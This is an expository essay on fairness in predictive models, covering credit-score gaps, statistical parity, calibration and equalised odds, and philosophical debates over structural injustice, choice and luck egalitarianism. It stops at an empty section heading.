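# Structural Injustice or Personal Choice: Explaining Group Differences in the Data Behind Predictive Models

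## How group differences in features become unequal predictions

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown about a person from facts on record. Usually a computer derives the rule from past cases. Banks use such models to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and parole authorities to judge who might reoffend. A bank, for example, has files on thousands of earlier borrowers, showing their debts, their history of paying bills and whether they repaid the loan. A computer finds the patterns that connect repayment with the rest of the file, and the bank applies those patterns to each new applicant and lends to those who look likely to repay.

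Suppose the bank finds that one social group gets loans much more often than another, although the model never received anyone's race or sex. The decisions differ because the two groups' records differ on average. Whether that is unfair seems to depend on why the records differ. If the members of one group borrowed carelessly by choice, and can fairly be held responsible for it, a model that reproduces the difference looks fair. If unjust social conditions left them less able to repay, correcting for the difference looks legitimate. Each view combines a factual claim about causes with a moral claim about what those causes justify, and either claim can be wrong. The questions are therefore where the differences come from and whether an unjust origin is enough to justify changing the decision.

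### From a record to a decision

A *feature* is a recorded fact about a person that the model uses, such as the number of late payments in the last two years. The *label* is the outcome that the model learns to predict, here whether the borrower repaid. The model uses the features to compute a *score*, which ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay, and the bank approves those who score above a *cut-off*. The best cut-off depends on how much the bank loses on a bad loan and how much it earns on a good one. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. This lender breaks even when six borrowers in seven repay, so it should refuse anyone whose chance of repaying is below about 86%.

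The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome, and it can differ greatly between groups. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for over 25 million people. At age 30, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of white Americans had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment in the previous four years.

The credit score in that study runs from 300 to 850 and predicts this kind of lateness. Credit bureaus may not use race, income, address or age to compute it. Yet the average score in 2020 was 719 for white Americans and 621 for Black Americans. Most of this difference comes from features that the bureaus may use. Differences in late payments statistically accounted for 65% of the gap, beyond what Bakker and colleagues could attribute to the type and age of people's accounts.

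Leaving group membership out of the data fails for a second reason, which is that the remaining features can together reveal it. *Classification* gives the example of web browsing. When it was written, American women were very slightly more likely than men to visit Pinterest. A visit to Pinterest is useless on its own for guessing someone's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such clues, and together they identify it fairly well. If using sex makes a model more accurate and the developer deletes it from the data, training will tend to reconstruct the same information from the remaining features.

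Better prediction would not close the gap either. If 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay a loan, a model that predicts every case correctly approves 80% of the first group and 60% of the second.

### Four definitions of a fair prediction

Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for judging such results, and four matter most here. In the formulas below, $A$ is the applicant's group, $Y$ is the label (1 if the person repays), $R$ is the score and $\hat{Y}$ is the decision (1 if the bank approves). $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$ is the probability of approval in group $a$.

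*Statistical parity*, also called independence, compares only the approval rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Demographic parity requires a bank to lend to each group at the same rate, whatever its members' repayment records. Because the formula does not include the label, a bank could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other. The second group would then build up a bad track record through no fault of its own.

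*Equal calibration* concerns what a score means:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=b) \quad \text{for every score } r$$

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score repay equally often, whichever group they belong to. Ordinary training often produces scores that are close to calibrated if the features reveal group membership well enough. American credit scores are far from calibrated. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of white borrowers fell seriously behind within four years.

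Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed *equalised odds* in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It compares people who have the same true outcome:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

Among applicants who would repay, the bank approves the same share of each group, and the same holds among applicants who would default. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so Bakker and colleagues looked at payments on accounts that people already held. They also compared average scores instead of approvals, a version of the same idea that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan call balance in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Among people who had no serious late payment over the next four years, Black borrowers' starting scores averaged 75 points below those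 of white borrowers, according to the study's *Online Appendix*. Among those who did fall behind, the gap was 39 points.

The same score fails both tests, in opposite directions. It understates the risk of Black borrowers as a group, who fall behind more often than white borrowers with the same score. Yet among borrowers who pay reliably, Black borrowers have lower scores on average than white borrowers. Whether the score is "biased" depends on which comparison one makes.

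*Individual fairness* drops the comparison of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues set it out in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011):

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are two applicants (so $y$ is no longer an outcome), and $d(x,y)$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how much they differ in ways that matter to the task. $M(x)$ gives applicant $x$'s chances of each decision, and $D$ is the distance between two sets of chances. Similar applicants must get similar treatment, so if two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points.

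The result then depends on $d$, and there is no agreed way to choose it. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of an employer who counts applicants as similar when they would accept a similarly low salary. That employer could satisfy the formula. Dwork and colleagues also showed that individual fairness ensures statistical parity only if the two groups are close under $d$, meaning that the members of one group would have to shift very little, on average, to make it look like the other. When the groups differ in ways that $d$ counts as relevant, treating similar people similarly leaves the approval rates unequal.

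### Why a bank cannot have all of them

When base rates differ, a model that makes mistakes can generally satisfy at most one of statistical parity, equal calibration and equalised odds. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed a conflict of this kind for the tools American courts use to predict reoffending, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan found one between calibration and balance. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans, and the bank meets equalised odds exactly by approving, in each group, 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

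| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 62% |
| Share of approved who repay | 95% | 87% |

The approval rates differ, so statistical parity fails. Calibration fails too, because for a yes-or-no decision it requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in each group, and here 95% repay in one and 87% in the other. Suppose the bank raises group B's approval rate to 76% by approving 140 more of its members. Only 60 of the people it had refused in that group would repay, so at least 80 of the new loans go to people who will default. The share of group B's defaulters who are approved then rises from 20% to at least 40%, and equalised odds no longer holds. A perfect model would satisfy both equalised odds and calibration, but as the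 80% and 60% example showed, it would still fail statistical parity.

The rules also reduce a lender's profit by different amounts. Hardt, Price and Srebro took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and calculated what a lender would earn under each rule, using one assumption about the cost of defaults. With a single cut-off for all races, the lender would keep 99.3% of the maximum profit. It would keep 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under statistical parity. Under a weaker rule, which equalises only the approval rate among people who would repay, it would keep 92.8%. These figures come from moving the cut-offs on an existing score, and a lender that retrained its model to satisfy the rule might lose less.

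Mathematics cannot determine which criterion to give up. The three group criteria depend only on how group, score, decision and outcome are jointly distributed in the data, and *Classification* points out that different histories can produce the same data. A gap in acceptance may come from a spiteful official or from an inequality that arose long before anyone applied, and the formulas give the same result for both. Individual fairness leaves the matter to whoever defines similarity. Connecting any of the criteria to a cause requires looking at what happened before the data existed.

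### Where the groups come apart

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separated the qualities that a decision maker would ideally judge from the stand-ins that the decision maker can observe. A college may care about perseverance, for instance, but have only a score from a questionnaire about it. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, added an earlier stage, innate potential, which they took from the philosopher John Rawls. Upbringing, schooling and work turn some of that potential into realised ability. Tests, CVs and credit files then turn ability into the measured features that lead to the decision.

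Groups can come apart at each step. *Measurement bias* enters between ability and feature, when the record makes two groups look further apart than they really are. Error that strikes everyone alike does not count. Friedler and colleagues cite research on the verbal questions of the SAT, an American college admission test. The questions worked differently for African-American test takers, which puts in doubt what their scores say about ability. (They call this "structural bias". Hertweck and colleagues avoid the phrase because people use it loosely for much else, and it is easy to confuse with structural injustice, which covers far more than faulty measurement.)

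*Life's bias* arises earlier, as potential develops into ability. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of two groups with the same average potential to become good salespeople. Members of the poorer group more often have to take odd jobs while members of the other do unpaid internships. By the time they apply for the same post, the second group really is better at selling, and an accurate CV will show it, so better measurement would not remove the difference.

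Life's bias is not always unjust. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a genetic disease that is more common in one population, and a health service that spends more on check-ups for that population. The extra care is an unequal circumstance that affects how people develop, so it counts as life's bias, but most people would think it fair. Whether a particular case is unjust depends on one's theory of justice. Also, nobody observes innate potential, so anyone who attributes a gap in ability to life's bias alone has assumed that the groups started out equal.

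A lending case in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) separates the two biases well. A bank notices that women in its files have repaid less often than men. It investigates and finds two likely reasons. Its clerks have been more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, and women are more often single parents, whose expenses are hard to predict.

Hertweck and colleagues classify the clerks' leniency as measurement bias. If a man and a woman each pay two weeks late and the clerk records only her delay, two equally reliable borrowers end up with different credit histories. This distorts the label as well as the features, because both come from the same files. A model tested against those files will look accurate, and even equalised odds will only ensure equal treatment of people with the same distorted label. Single parenthood, by contrast, is a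 case of life's bias. In that case the woman's file is correct, and she is in fact more likely to miss a payment on her next loan as well.

The two reasons call for different remedies. If the bank corrects its records for its clerks' leniency, it predicts repayment better, so even a lender interested only in profit would want to do it. Ignoring the effect of single parenthood makes the predictions worse, and somebody has to bear the cost. The two reasons can overlap, though. A man who gets two more weeks may repay a loan on which he would otherwise have defaulted. The leniency has then changed what he did as well as what the bank recorded, and part of its effect belongs with the unequal circumstances.

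The case is hypothetical, although Binns had looked at a German credit dataset in which women had the favourable label 11 percentage points less often than men. Recent American data show no similar gap between men and women. In the *Online Appendix* to the credit study, the average credit score is 719 for both white men and white women, 620 for Black men, and 622 for Black women.

Friedler and colleagues concluded that designers should state openly what they assume about the groups and the measurements, because they cannot settle these questions from the data. In Binns's moral framing, a decision maker who attributes a gap mostly to personal choices will favour different fairness measures from one who attributes it mostly to unjust structures. He thought that attributing the gap mostly to personal choices was perhaps implausible in the lending case. Both explanations concern the years between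 innate potential and realised ability, when people make choices and circumstances limit what they can choose, and the bank's records mostly begin after those years.

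## What a choice explanation and a structural explanation each claim

An employer's model might use the number of years an applicant has worked without a break. Suppose the women in the employer's files have fewer such years than the men, on average. At least five explanations are possible, and each implies a different way to close the gap.

| Explanation | Where the gap comes from | What would close it |
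|---|---|---|
| Innate difference | Women have less inborn aptitude for long careers | No social change |
| Measurement bias | The files treat a woman's parental leave as a break and a man's sabbatical as service | Correct files |
| Prejudice | Managers dismiss mothers because they think little of them | Managers without the prejudice |
| Choice | More women than men decide to stop work, and they are responsible for doing so | Different decisions from the same options |
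| Structure | Wages, childcare and working hours give women and men different options | Different options |

In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, Sally Haslanger (2015) distinguishes three explanations of why women remain poorer than men: innate difference, individual preference and structure. In her version of the preference explanation, women care more than men about time with their children and give up well-paid work to get it. A *choice explanation* in the full sense adds the moral claim that one can hold the women responsible for the result. A *structural explanation* attributes a group difference to the different options and constraints that social arrangements give the groups. This is only a causal claim. The arrangements might be just, so anyone who calls the gap an injustice needs a further argument.

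Prejudice is easy to confuse with structure, because people use the word "discrimination" for both. An explanation by prejudice rests on what goes on in a decision maker's mind. In *Social structure, narrative and explanation* (2015), Haslanger argued that implicit bias (prejudice that people are not aware of) cannot by itself explain why injustice persists, because it concerns only individuals. Valerie Soon's *Social structural explanation* (2021) gives an example from American housing. White homeowners support strict limits on building because they want stable property values and good schools. The limits keep house prices high, which shuts out many people of colour. Homeowners vote this way whether or not they hold racist beliefs, so segregation could continue even if those beliefs disappeared.

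### Injustice without a wrongdoer

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave an influential account of how this can happen. Her *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. Sandy has to leave her run-down building when a developer buys it to convert it into condominiums. Her commute on two buses takes more than three hours a day, so she looks for a flat near work. The few flats there are very expensive. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from her job and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. Then she learns she must deposit three months' rent, as most landlords require. She does not have the money and may become homeless.

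Nobody in the story behaves badly, and one letting agent even goes out of his way to help. Sandy's trouble isn't plain bad luck either, because a shortage of cheap housing is predictable when property markets, planning and lending work as usual. Some buyers of the new condominiums may realise that such purchases push out poorer tenants, but none of them can trace Sandy's eviction to their own purchase.

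Young used "structure" to mean the rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings that people find in place when they act, together with the combined results of their actions. Roads and railway lines are part of it, because past planners chose their routes, which now limit where people can live and work. Structures also depend on people continuing to act on them. For example, families move to the suburbs because they believe life there is safer and more comfortable. Their money brings better schools and shops, while the city districts they leave become poorer, so the belief comes true. Sandy shares this belief, so she looks for a flat in the suburbs, where she cannot afford one.

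*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) says structural injustice exists when the combined actions of people within institutions put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination or of losing the means "to develop and exercise their capacities", while enabling others to dominate or giving them abundant resources. This can happen while everyone pursues ordinary goals within accepted rules, though some people may also do wrong. In some garment factories, for example, managers commit crimes by hiring thugs to beat workers. Punishing those managers would still leave the other workers badly off, because competition and pressure from buyers push each supplier to keep its costs down.

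Every structure both limits people and makes things possible for them, so on this definition a constraint is not unjust in itself. The injustice lies in how the structure limits and enables people, and in what happens to their opportunities. Young noted that some people would dispute that Sandy's case is unjust, and for the rest of her lecture she assumed that it was, without proving it. A reader can accept every cause in the story and still call the outcome a misfortune. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, offers a reason to call it an injustice: an affluent society should leave no one so insecure, particularly when others benefit from the practices that caused the insecurity.

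Sandy's own decisions also played a part. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Barry and Ferracioli, 2013) reports that Young accepted it would have been prudent for Sandy to gain more skills before she had children, but thought such facts "not very relevant to the judgment of injustice". They help explain how Sandy ended up in a precarious position, but the judgment of injustice is about whether anyone should be in that position at all.

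### Why Mary got the A

Haslanger uses an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel to illustrate the difference between explaining who ends up in a position and explaining why the position exists. A teacher grades 50 students on a curve. Before the exam, he decides to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper and gets the A.

Mary got the A because she wrote the best paper in the class. The fact that her paper was original and thoughtful is not enough to explain the grade, because several classmates may have written original and thoughtful papers and received Bs.

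Only one student got an A because the teacher decided to give only one. No fact about Mary or her classmates explains this, since there would still have been one A if all 50 had worked twice as hard.

A little arithmetic shows how much the teacher's decision settles. With three grades and 50 students there are $3^{50}$ possible results for the class, or about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$. The curve allows only

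$$\frac{50!}{1!\,24!\,25!} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{15}$$

of them, which is roughly one in 230 million, and every one of those has exactly one A. The students' papers determine which of the remaining results occurs. An explanation that mentions only the papers leaves out why all the others were impossible.

Few social arrangements fix a total this strictly. No one decides in advance how many women will leave their jobs, for example. Most social patterns are more like a Galton board, an example Haslanger (2012) used in the lecture handout *Social Explanation and Social Structure*. A Galton board is an upright board with rows of pegs, and balls dropped in at the top bounce down into a row of slots. Where a particular ball lands is a matter of chance, but the overall pattern is predictable. Few balls reach the slots at either end because of how the board is laid out.

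### Larry and Lisa

Unlike balls, people have reasons for what they do. Haslanger's main case, drawn from the philosophers Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd, is about a couple with good reasons. Larry and Lisa are equally intelligent, educated, experienced at work, and able to look after a home and a child. They have equal power in their relationship and no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby, Lulu. Decent childcare in their community costs more than they can afford, and women there earn on average 75% of what men earn. Unless the couple have reason to think their own earnings will be unusual, it is reasonable for Larry to keep working full-time and for Lisa to cut back. In Haslanger's later discussion of the case, Lisa quits her job.

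Suppose, using invented figures, that Larry can expect to earn \$40,000 a year and Lisa \$30,000, and that childcare costs \$45,000. The table shows what the family has left each year, assuming it pays for childcare only when both parents work.

| | Both work | Lisa stops | Larry stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case as described | \$25,000 | \$40,000 | \$30,000 |
| Lisa also earns \$40,000 | \$35,000 | \$40,000 | \$40,000 |
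| Childcare costs \$10,000 | \$60,000 | \$40,000 | \$30,000 |

The family is best off if Lisa stops working. If she and Larry earned the same, one parent would still stay at home, but there would be no financial reason for it to be Lisa. If childcare were cheap, both would keep working, even though Lisa earned less. So the wage gap explains why Lisa stops working and Larry does not, and the price of childcare explains why either has to stop. Lisa's wish to do what is best for her family explains neither, because Larry has the same wish.

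In this case, known as the "invisible foot", the decision then helps preserve the conditions that led to it. Larry gains experience and, with it, more power in the relationship, while Lisa would find it harder to leave him. Employers see women as more likely to give up their careers. They pay less for the jobs they expect women to take, and a woman who wants a better one has to prove that she is exceptional. Women's wages stay low, so the next couple has the same financial reason to make the same decision.

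Lisa's choice is real, and Haslanger uses a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske to show how it fits with the structural explanation. A *triggering cause* makes something happen at a particular time. A *structuring cause* explains why the trigger has that effect and not another. For example, Clyde stands up when he does because the Queen enters the room. He stands, instead of clapping or taking off his hat, because he is her subject and etiquette requires subjects to stand. Similarly, Lisa leaves work when she does because she decides to. Wages, childcare prices and her employer's terms explain why caring properly for Lulu required someone to give up a job, and why that person was Lisa.

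The structural explanation also covers people who are unlike Lisa. Mona had a different upbringing and cares about different things, but if she faces the same wages and prices, she may well do the same. So, as Soon points out, we cannot infer people's values from their choices. A feminist who dislikes housework may leave her job for the same financial reasons as a woman who thinks mothers belong at home.

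But Haslanger goes too far when she calls quitting Lisa's "only real option" as a wife and mother. The couple has other options, though they are worse. In the original description Lisa could also work part-time or take a less demanding job, and in the table Larry could stay at home if the family accepted \$10,000 less.

### Structure as a causal constraint

The philosopher of science Lauren Ross has a vocabulary that fits Lisa's situation better. *What is social structural explanation?* (Ross, 2023) relies on a common test for causes, under which $X$ causes $Y$ if an intervention that changed $X$, under some set of background conditions, would change $Y$. In one of its examples, which comes from Haslanger, Jason takes the first bus of the day to a factory job that starts at 6 a.m. The city cuts his route. He is too poor to travel any other way, his manager has no other shift to give him,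 and he loses the job. He would have kept the job if the bus had kept running, so the cut caused the loss. If the bus had kept running and Jason had decided not to take it, his choice would have been the cause.

On this account structure and choice are *interacting causes*, which means that what each can do depends on the state of the other. A torch works similarly. Its switch does nothing without a battery, and the battery does nothing while the switch is off. But structure is also a special sort of cause, which Ross calls a *causal constraint*, and it has four further features:

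- It limits which outcomes are possible.
- People usually think of it as external to the process it limits.
- It changes slowly compared with a person's mind.
- It shapes an outcome without triggering it.

Constraints differ in strength. An extreme constraint allows only one outcome whatever the person wants, as in Jason's case. A strong constraint leaves several outcomes open but makes some of them much easier or more sensible than others. Someone without a car can still walk five miles to buy fresh vegetables, but fewer people will do it than if the shop were one mile away. Lisa is under a strong constraint. The weaker the constraint, the more of the outcome choice explains.

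Ross designed her account partly to repair a weakness in Haslanger's. Haslanger compares a person in a social structure to a dog treat inside a ball. When the ball rolls into a gully, the treat ends up there too, whatever its flavour, because it is part of something larger. Ross objects that Jason is part of many larger things, including his family, his church and the population of the Earth, and none of them explains why he lost his job. We need to know what about the larger thing restricted him. This requirement seems right, and it also makes structural explanations easier to test, because a city can change a bus timetable and then see who keeps their jobs. Explanations that cite "patriarchy" or "capitalism" are harder to test. Soon notes that each term names many connected practices, and it may be impossible to change one while everything else stays the same. Ross's own account covers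 only resources and material conditions, and she leaves social norms for later work.

### Does this leave people out?

Many people dislike structural explanations because they seem to present people as making no more decisions than the dog treat in the ball. Barry and Ferracioli describe a political form of this complaint. The social theorists Charles Murray and Lawrence Mead accused those who shaped American social policy in the 1960s and 1970s of explaining poverty and crime purely by structure, as if poor people made no decisions of their own. Some philosophers have a more technical worry. They cannot see how a structure could affect what people do except through their minds, in which case an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires should be enough.

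Haslanger replies that a structure need not push anyone, because it can affect behaviour by setting people's options. Clyde is free when he stands up for the Queen, and Lisa's decision can be both rational and autonomous. One can find an injustice here without doubting Lisa's judgment, by comparing the options each parent has. Larry can keep his job, provide the larger of the two incomes and know that Lulu has good care. Lisa cannot have all three. If she keeps her job and Larry stays at home, the family lives on the smaller income. If both work, they cannot afford decent care for Lulu. Lisa picks the best of her options, but they are still worse than Larry's.

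This reply allows that poor people and women make decisions. Soon adds that it treats people who go along with an unjust arrangement as sensible agents in a bad position, whereas theories that blame ideology tend to treat them as deceived. The reply works less well when an option never occurs to someone. Many girls who would make good engineers never consider the job, so they have not decided against it. In such cases the structure has influenced what they want or notice, so it does work through their minds.

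Structures also give actions their social meaning. Marin argues in *Structural Responsibility* that philosophers overlook this when they reduce structures to constraints. In an example from Haslanger's handout, Lisa can expect approval if she gives up work for her child, while Larry can expect disapproval for doing the same, so equal pay would not make their options fully equal. If the couple then decided that Lisa should stay at home, they might say that they simply preferred it. The preference would be genuine, but other people's approval and disapproval would have helped to form it. Psychology also influences structure. Soon points out that social norms exist partly in people's heads, which blurs the line between structure and psychology in such cases.

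### When the explanations compete

Choice and structure both truly explain why Lisa left her job. The two explanations can conflict when the question is why women have fewer years of continuous employment than men. If the cause is that women want different things, the gap should remain when both groups have the same options, but if the cause is structural, the gap should shrink. Both causes may contribute, which makes it tempting to ask what percentage of the gap each explains.

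When causes interact, there may be no correct percentage to assign to each. Imagine a thousand couples like Larry and Lisa, who toss a coin to decide which parent stops work when the money does not favour either. Equal pay alone would close the gap between the men and the women, because about as many fathers as mothers would stop work. Cheap childcare alone would also close it, because no one would stop. Each factor accounts for the whole gap, so their shares add up to 200%. Barry and Ferracioli report that Young thought it a mistake to believe one could separate the effects of choice and circumstance. She was often right about shares of this kind. We can still ask what a particular change, such as a childcare subsidy or a pay rise, would do.

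People may agree on all of this and still disagree about which factor to call the cause. When a hurricane wrecks a town with poor infrastructure, one person may blame the storm and another the infrastructure, without either being wrong about the facts. Soon discusses the philosopher Robin Zheng's view that we single out as causes whatever we are "willing and prepared to change". Someone who sees wages and childcare as fixed will tend to say that Lisa's choice caused the break in her career, while someone who thinks the government should pay for childcare will tend to blame its price.

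There is also a conflict over responsibility. The structural explanation of Lisa's break can be true and her decision can still be free, but that leaves open whether she should bear the consequences for the rest of her career. Whether choosing from unequal options makes the resulting inequality fair is a moral question, and explaining what caused her break does not answer it.

An employer who reads Lisa's application some years later sees only that she stopped work for a time. Jason's file, or that of someone who went travelling, might correctly show a break of the same length. Lisa's entry accurately shows that she has less recent experience than Larry, but it can mislead an employer who treats it as a measure of commitment to work, since she and Larry may have been equally committed when the family's finances favoured his job over hers. Using it that way adds measurement bias to a difference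 that began with structure. If many employers use models that mark applicants down for such breaks, women as a group will earn less, and couples who have a baby will have a stronger reason to decide that the mother should stop work.

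## When choice justifies an inequality, and whether it can do so between groups

Two colleagues earn the same salary for twenty years. One saves a fifth of it and ends up owning a house, while the other spends it all and ends up in debt. Most people would see nothing unfair in this, because the second colleague could have saved too. They might judge it differently if the second colleague had spent the money on care for a sick parent. And if most of the savers in a whole country were men and most of the people in debt were women, "they could have saved too" would seem incomplete, since millions of separate decisions do not differ by sex without some reason.

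### Choice and luck

Luck egalitarianism gives choice a larger role than most theories of equality do. In *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), Richard Arneson, one of its defenders, sets out the ideal that people's prospects in life should differ only because of voluntary choices or faulty conduct for which we can reasonably hold them responsible. A luck egalitarian objects when people are worse off because of an inherited disease or poor parents, but not when they are worse off because they lost a bet.

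The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of luck egalitarianism, gave the view its name in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), which traces it through the work of Ronald Dworkin, G. A. Cohen and others. Dworkin drew its central distinction, between option luck and brute luck, in 1981. *Option luck* is how a gamble turns out when someone takes it willingly and knows the possible consequences. *Brute luck* is how other risks turn out, including those that people did not know about or could not avoid. A gambler's losses at roulette are bad option luck, and blindness from birth is bad brute luck.

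Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. If everyone can buy flood cover on the same terms, a homeowner who declines it chooses to bear the risk of a flood. Nobody can insure against blindness from birth, so Dworkin asked what cover people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk. He argued that the state should then collect taxes and pay compensation as if they had bought it.

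Cohen praised Dworkin for bringing into egalitarian thought the political right's most powerful idea, that people should answer for their choices. But he thought Dworkin drew the line between choice and luck in the wrong place, and they disagreed about tastes. Suppose two people have equal money, but one can enjoy only expensive hobbies. Dworkin held that each has a fair share and must live within it. Cohen replied that people do not choose many of their tastes, or what it costs to satisfy them, so we may owe some help to a person who cannot give up an expensive one.

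The example sounds frivolous, but the same disagreement affects how one judges a gap between groups. Suppose women on average want more time with their children than men do, and never chose to want it. Dworkin can still hold them responsible for acting on the wish. Cohen cannot, at least not for the whole cost. (Dworkin later said that he was not a luck egalitarian.)

### Fair rules and fair exchanges

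John Rawls started from a society's rules instead of each person's past choices. As Hertweck and colleagues summarise his theory, inequalities that reflect people's different native talents and motivations are just if social class at birth does not influence them and the institutions that produce them give the least advantaged the best prospects possible. A gifted surgeon may then earn more than a hospital porter, although neither chose their gifts, provided that the surgeon's high pay helps the worst off and the porter's child has the same chance of becoming a surgeon as an equally gifted and motivated child of the surgeon. A luck egalitarian would object that the surgeon still profits from undeserved talent. Hertweck and colleagues think both theories would condemn today's United States, so the disagreement matters less in practice than in theory.

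Libertarians treat choice as consent. In Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season \$250,000 richer. Chamberlain's height was luck, and hardly anyone else could have earned money this way. Nozick still thought the result was just, because the fans owned the money and paid it willingly. He did not require an equal start, but he cared how people had acquired their property, and he accepted that society should correct the effects of past theft and fraud. A libertarian can therefore object to a wealth gap that results from slavery or stolen land, but not to one that results from talent, taste or lucky parents.

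### When the choice is to look after someone

Anderson objects that luck egalitarians abandon people who choose badly, and also some who choose well. In one of her cases, an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn, causes a crash and needs a respirator to stay alive. On the strictest version of the theory, which she attributes to Eric Rakowski, the driver has no claim of justice to further treatment. *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* (Knight, 2005) replies that none of the philosophers Anderson criticises would let him die. Knight argues that a humane society will treat him anyway, and that it would be unfair if only careful people paid for this. Everyone should therefore pay taxes towards a public health service, which can still bill the driver if he can afford to pay.

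Anderson's argument about carers is harder to answer. Most people who look after children or sick relatives are women. The work earns little or nothing and leaves little time for a paid job, so carers tend to depend on a partner's wage, live on benefits or become very poor. Dependence on a man's wage also exposes women to violence and exploitation. Yet many carers took on the work voluntarily and could foresee these consequences. Rakowski treats such care as a way of life that people may follow out of conviction, but not at other people's expense. John Roemer explained Arneson's and Cohen's position by saying that society owes people no compensation for their moral views. Anderson calls this "egalitarianism for egoists alone", because it implies that anyone who wants to avoid poverty should care for nobody else.

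Knight concedes that luck egalitarians had not fully dealt with feminist criticism of markets. But he argues that governments already write the rules of every market and can pay carers more than an unregulated market would. Everyone benefits when somebody raises the next generation, and if carers stopped, society would have to meet the cost itself. A follower of Dworkin could add that people would have insured themselves against becoming unsupported carers.

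Eyal (2007), in *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice*, changes the principle itself, arguing that only a *culpable* choice, one that is free and at least somewhat wrong, can justify a disadvantage. He imagines a fire in which a man called Hero hears a baby crying in a neighbour's house. Hero puts out the fire there and loses his own empty house. Another neighbour, Inconsiderate, also hears the baby but rushes to save his own house, and loses it anyway. The government compensates only Inconsiderate, perhaps to encourage people to protect their homes. Eyal thinks this is unjust to Hero, even though Hero chose freely.

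On this version of the theory, a carer's poverty is unjust because she has done nothing wrong. But someone who loses a harmless bet has done nothing wrong either, and most luck egalitarians would not compensate that loss. Eyal accepts that his change brings the theory closer to plain equality of outcome.

Anderson herself would give up comparing luck with choice. She wants a society in which people can live as equals, without exploitation or humiliation. In *Reply* (1999), her answer to three critics, she says an adult's claim to a decent income normally depends on doing some productive work, which includes looking after dependants.

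Any of these proposals would help Lisa, the mother in Haslanger's example who gave up her job to look after a baby, without denying that she chose freely. But Knight's defence of luck egalitarianism also limits what choice can justify. If the government may decide how much carers should receive, someone's choice to be a carer doesn't determine how poor she should be, and we need a separate view of how much worse off that choice should leave her.

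### From individual choices to a group difference

Dworkin saw nothing to be said for equality of outcome, but Phillips (2004), in *Defending equality of outcome*, defended it between groups as an indicator of equal opportunity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* reports. If women and men had the same opportunities, we would expect them to reach similar positions, so a lasting gap is a sign that their opportunities differ. *Foundations for measuring equality*, a discussion paper for a British government review, warns that equality of outcome risks ignoring differences in people's values and the importance of their own agency. This problem is serious when comparing two people but smaller when comparing large groups, because individual differences should largely cancel out.

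Other egalitarians doubt that group averages matter at all, though health researchers use them constantly. *Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology* (2014) gives the example of neurologists in Corpus Christi, Texas, who found that strokes were 1.5 times as common among Mexican American residents aged 60 to 74 as among non-Hispanic white residents of the same age. They called this a disparity without measuring inequality between individuals. But Lippert-Rasmussen (2007), in *My Choice, Our Choice*, points out that taking from the worst-off men and giving to the best-off women could make men and women equal on average, which would hardly be an improvement. It is more sensible to treat a gap between groups as evidence of injustice, as Phillips did, than as the injustice itself.

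Hertweck and colleagues give a version of the argument that starts from innate potential. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The groups have equal innate potential.
2. Individuals make different choices, and they are responsible for at least some of them.
3. If one group makes a certain choice far more often, something outside its members' control explains the difference.
4. So a difference between the groups cannot rest on choice alone.

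A simple calculation shows why this is appealing. Suppose each parent in two groups of 10,000 independently has a 30% chance of leaving work. The shares who leave will differ by more than two percentage points only about once in 500 times. If the actual gap is twenty points, the chances were not the same in both groups. Whatever made them differ is associated with group membership, and people do not choose their sex or ancestry.

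Hertweck and colleagues raised this argument as an objection to their own claim that life's bias, the effect of unequal circumstances on how people develop, is sometimes just. They thought the objection failed. Each of its premises is also more complicated than it looks.

### Equal potential and different wishes

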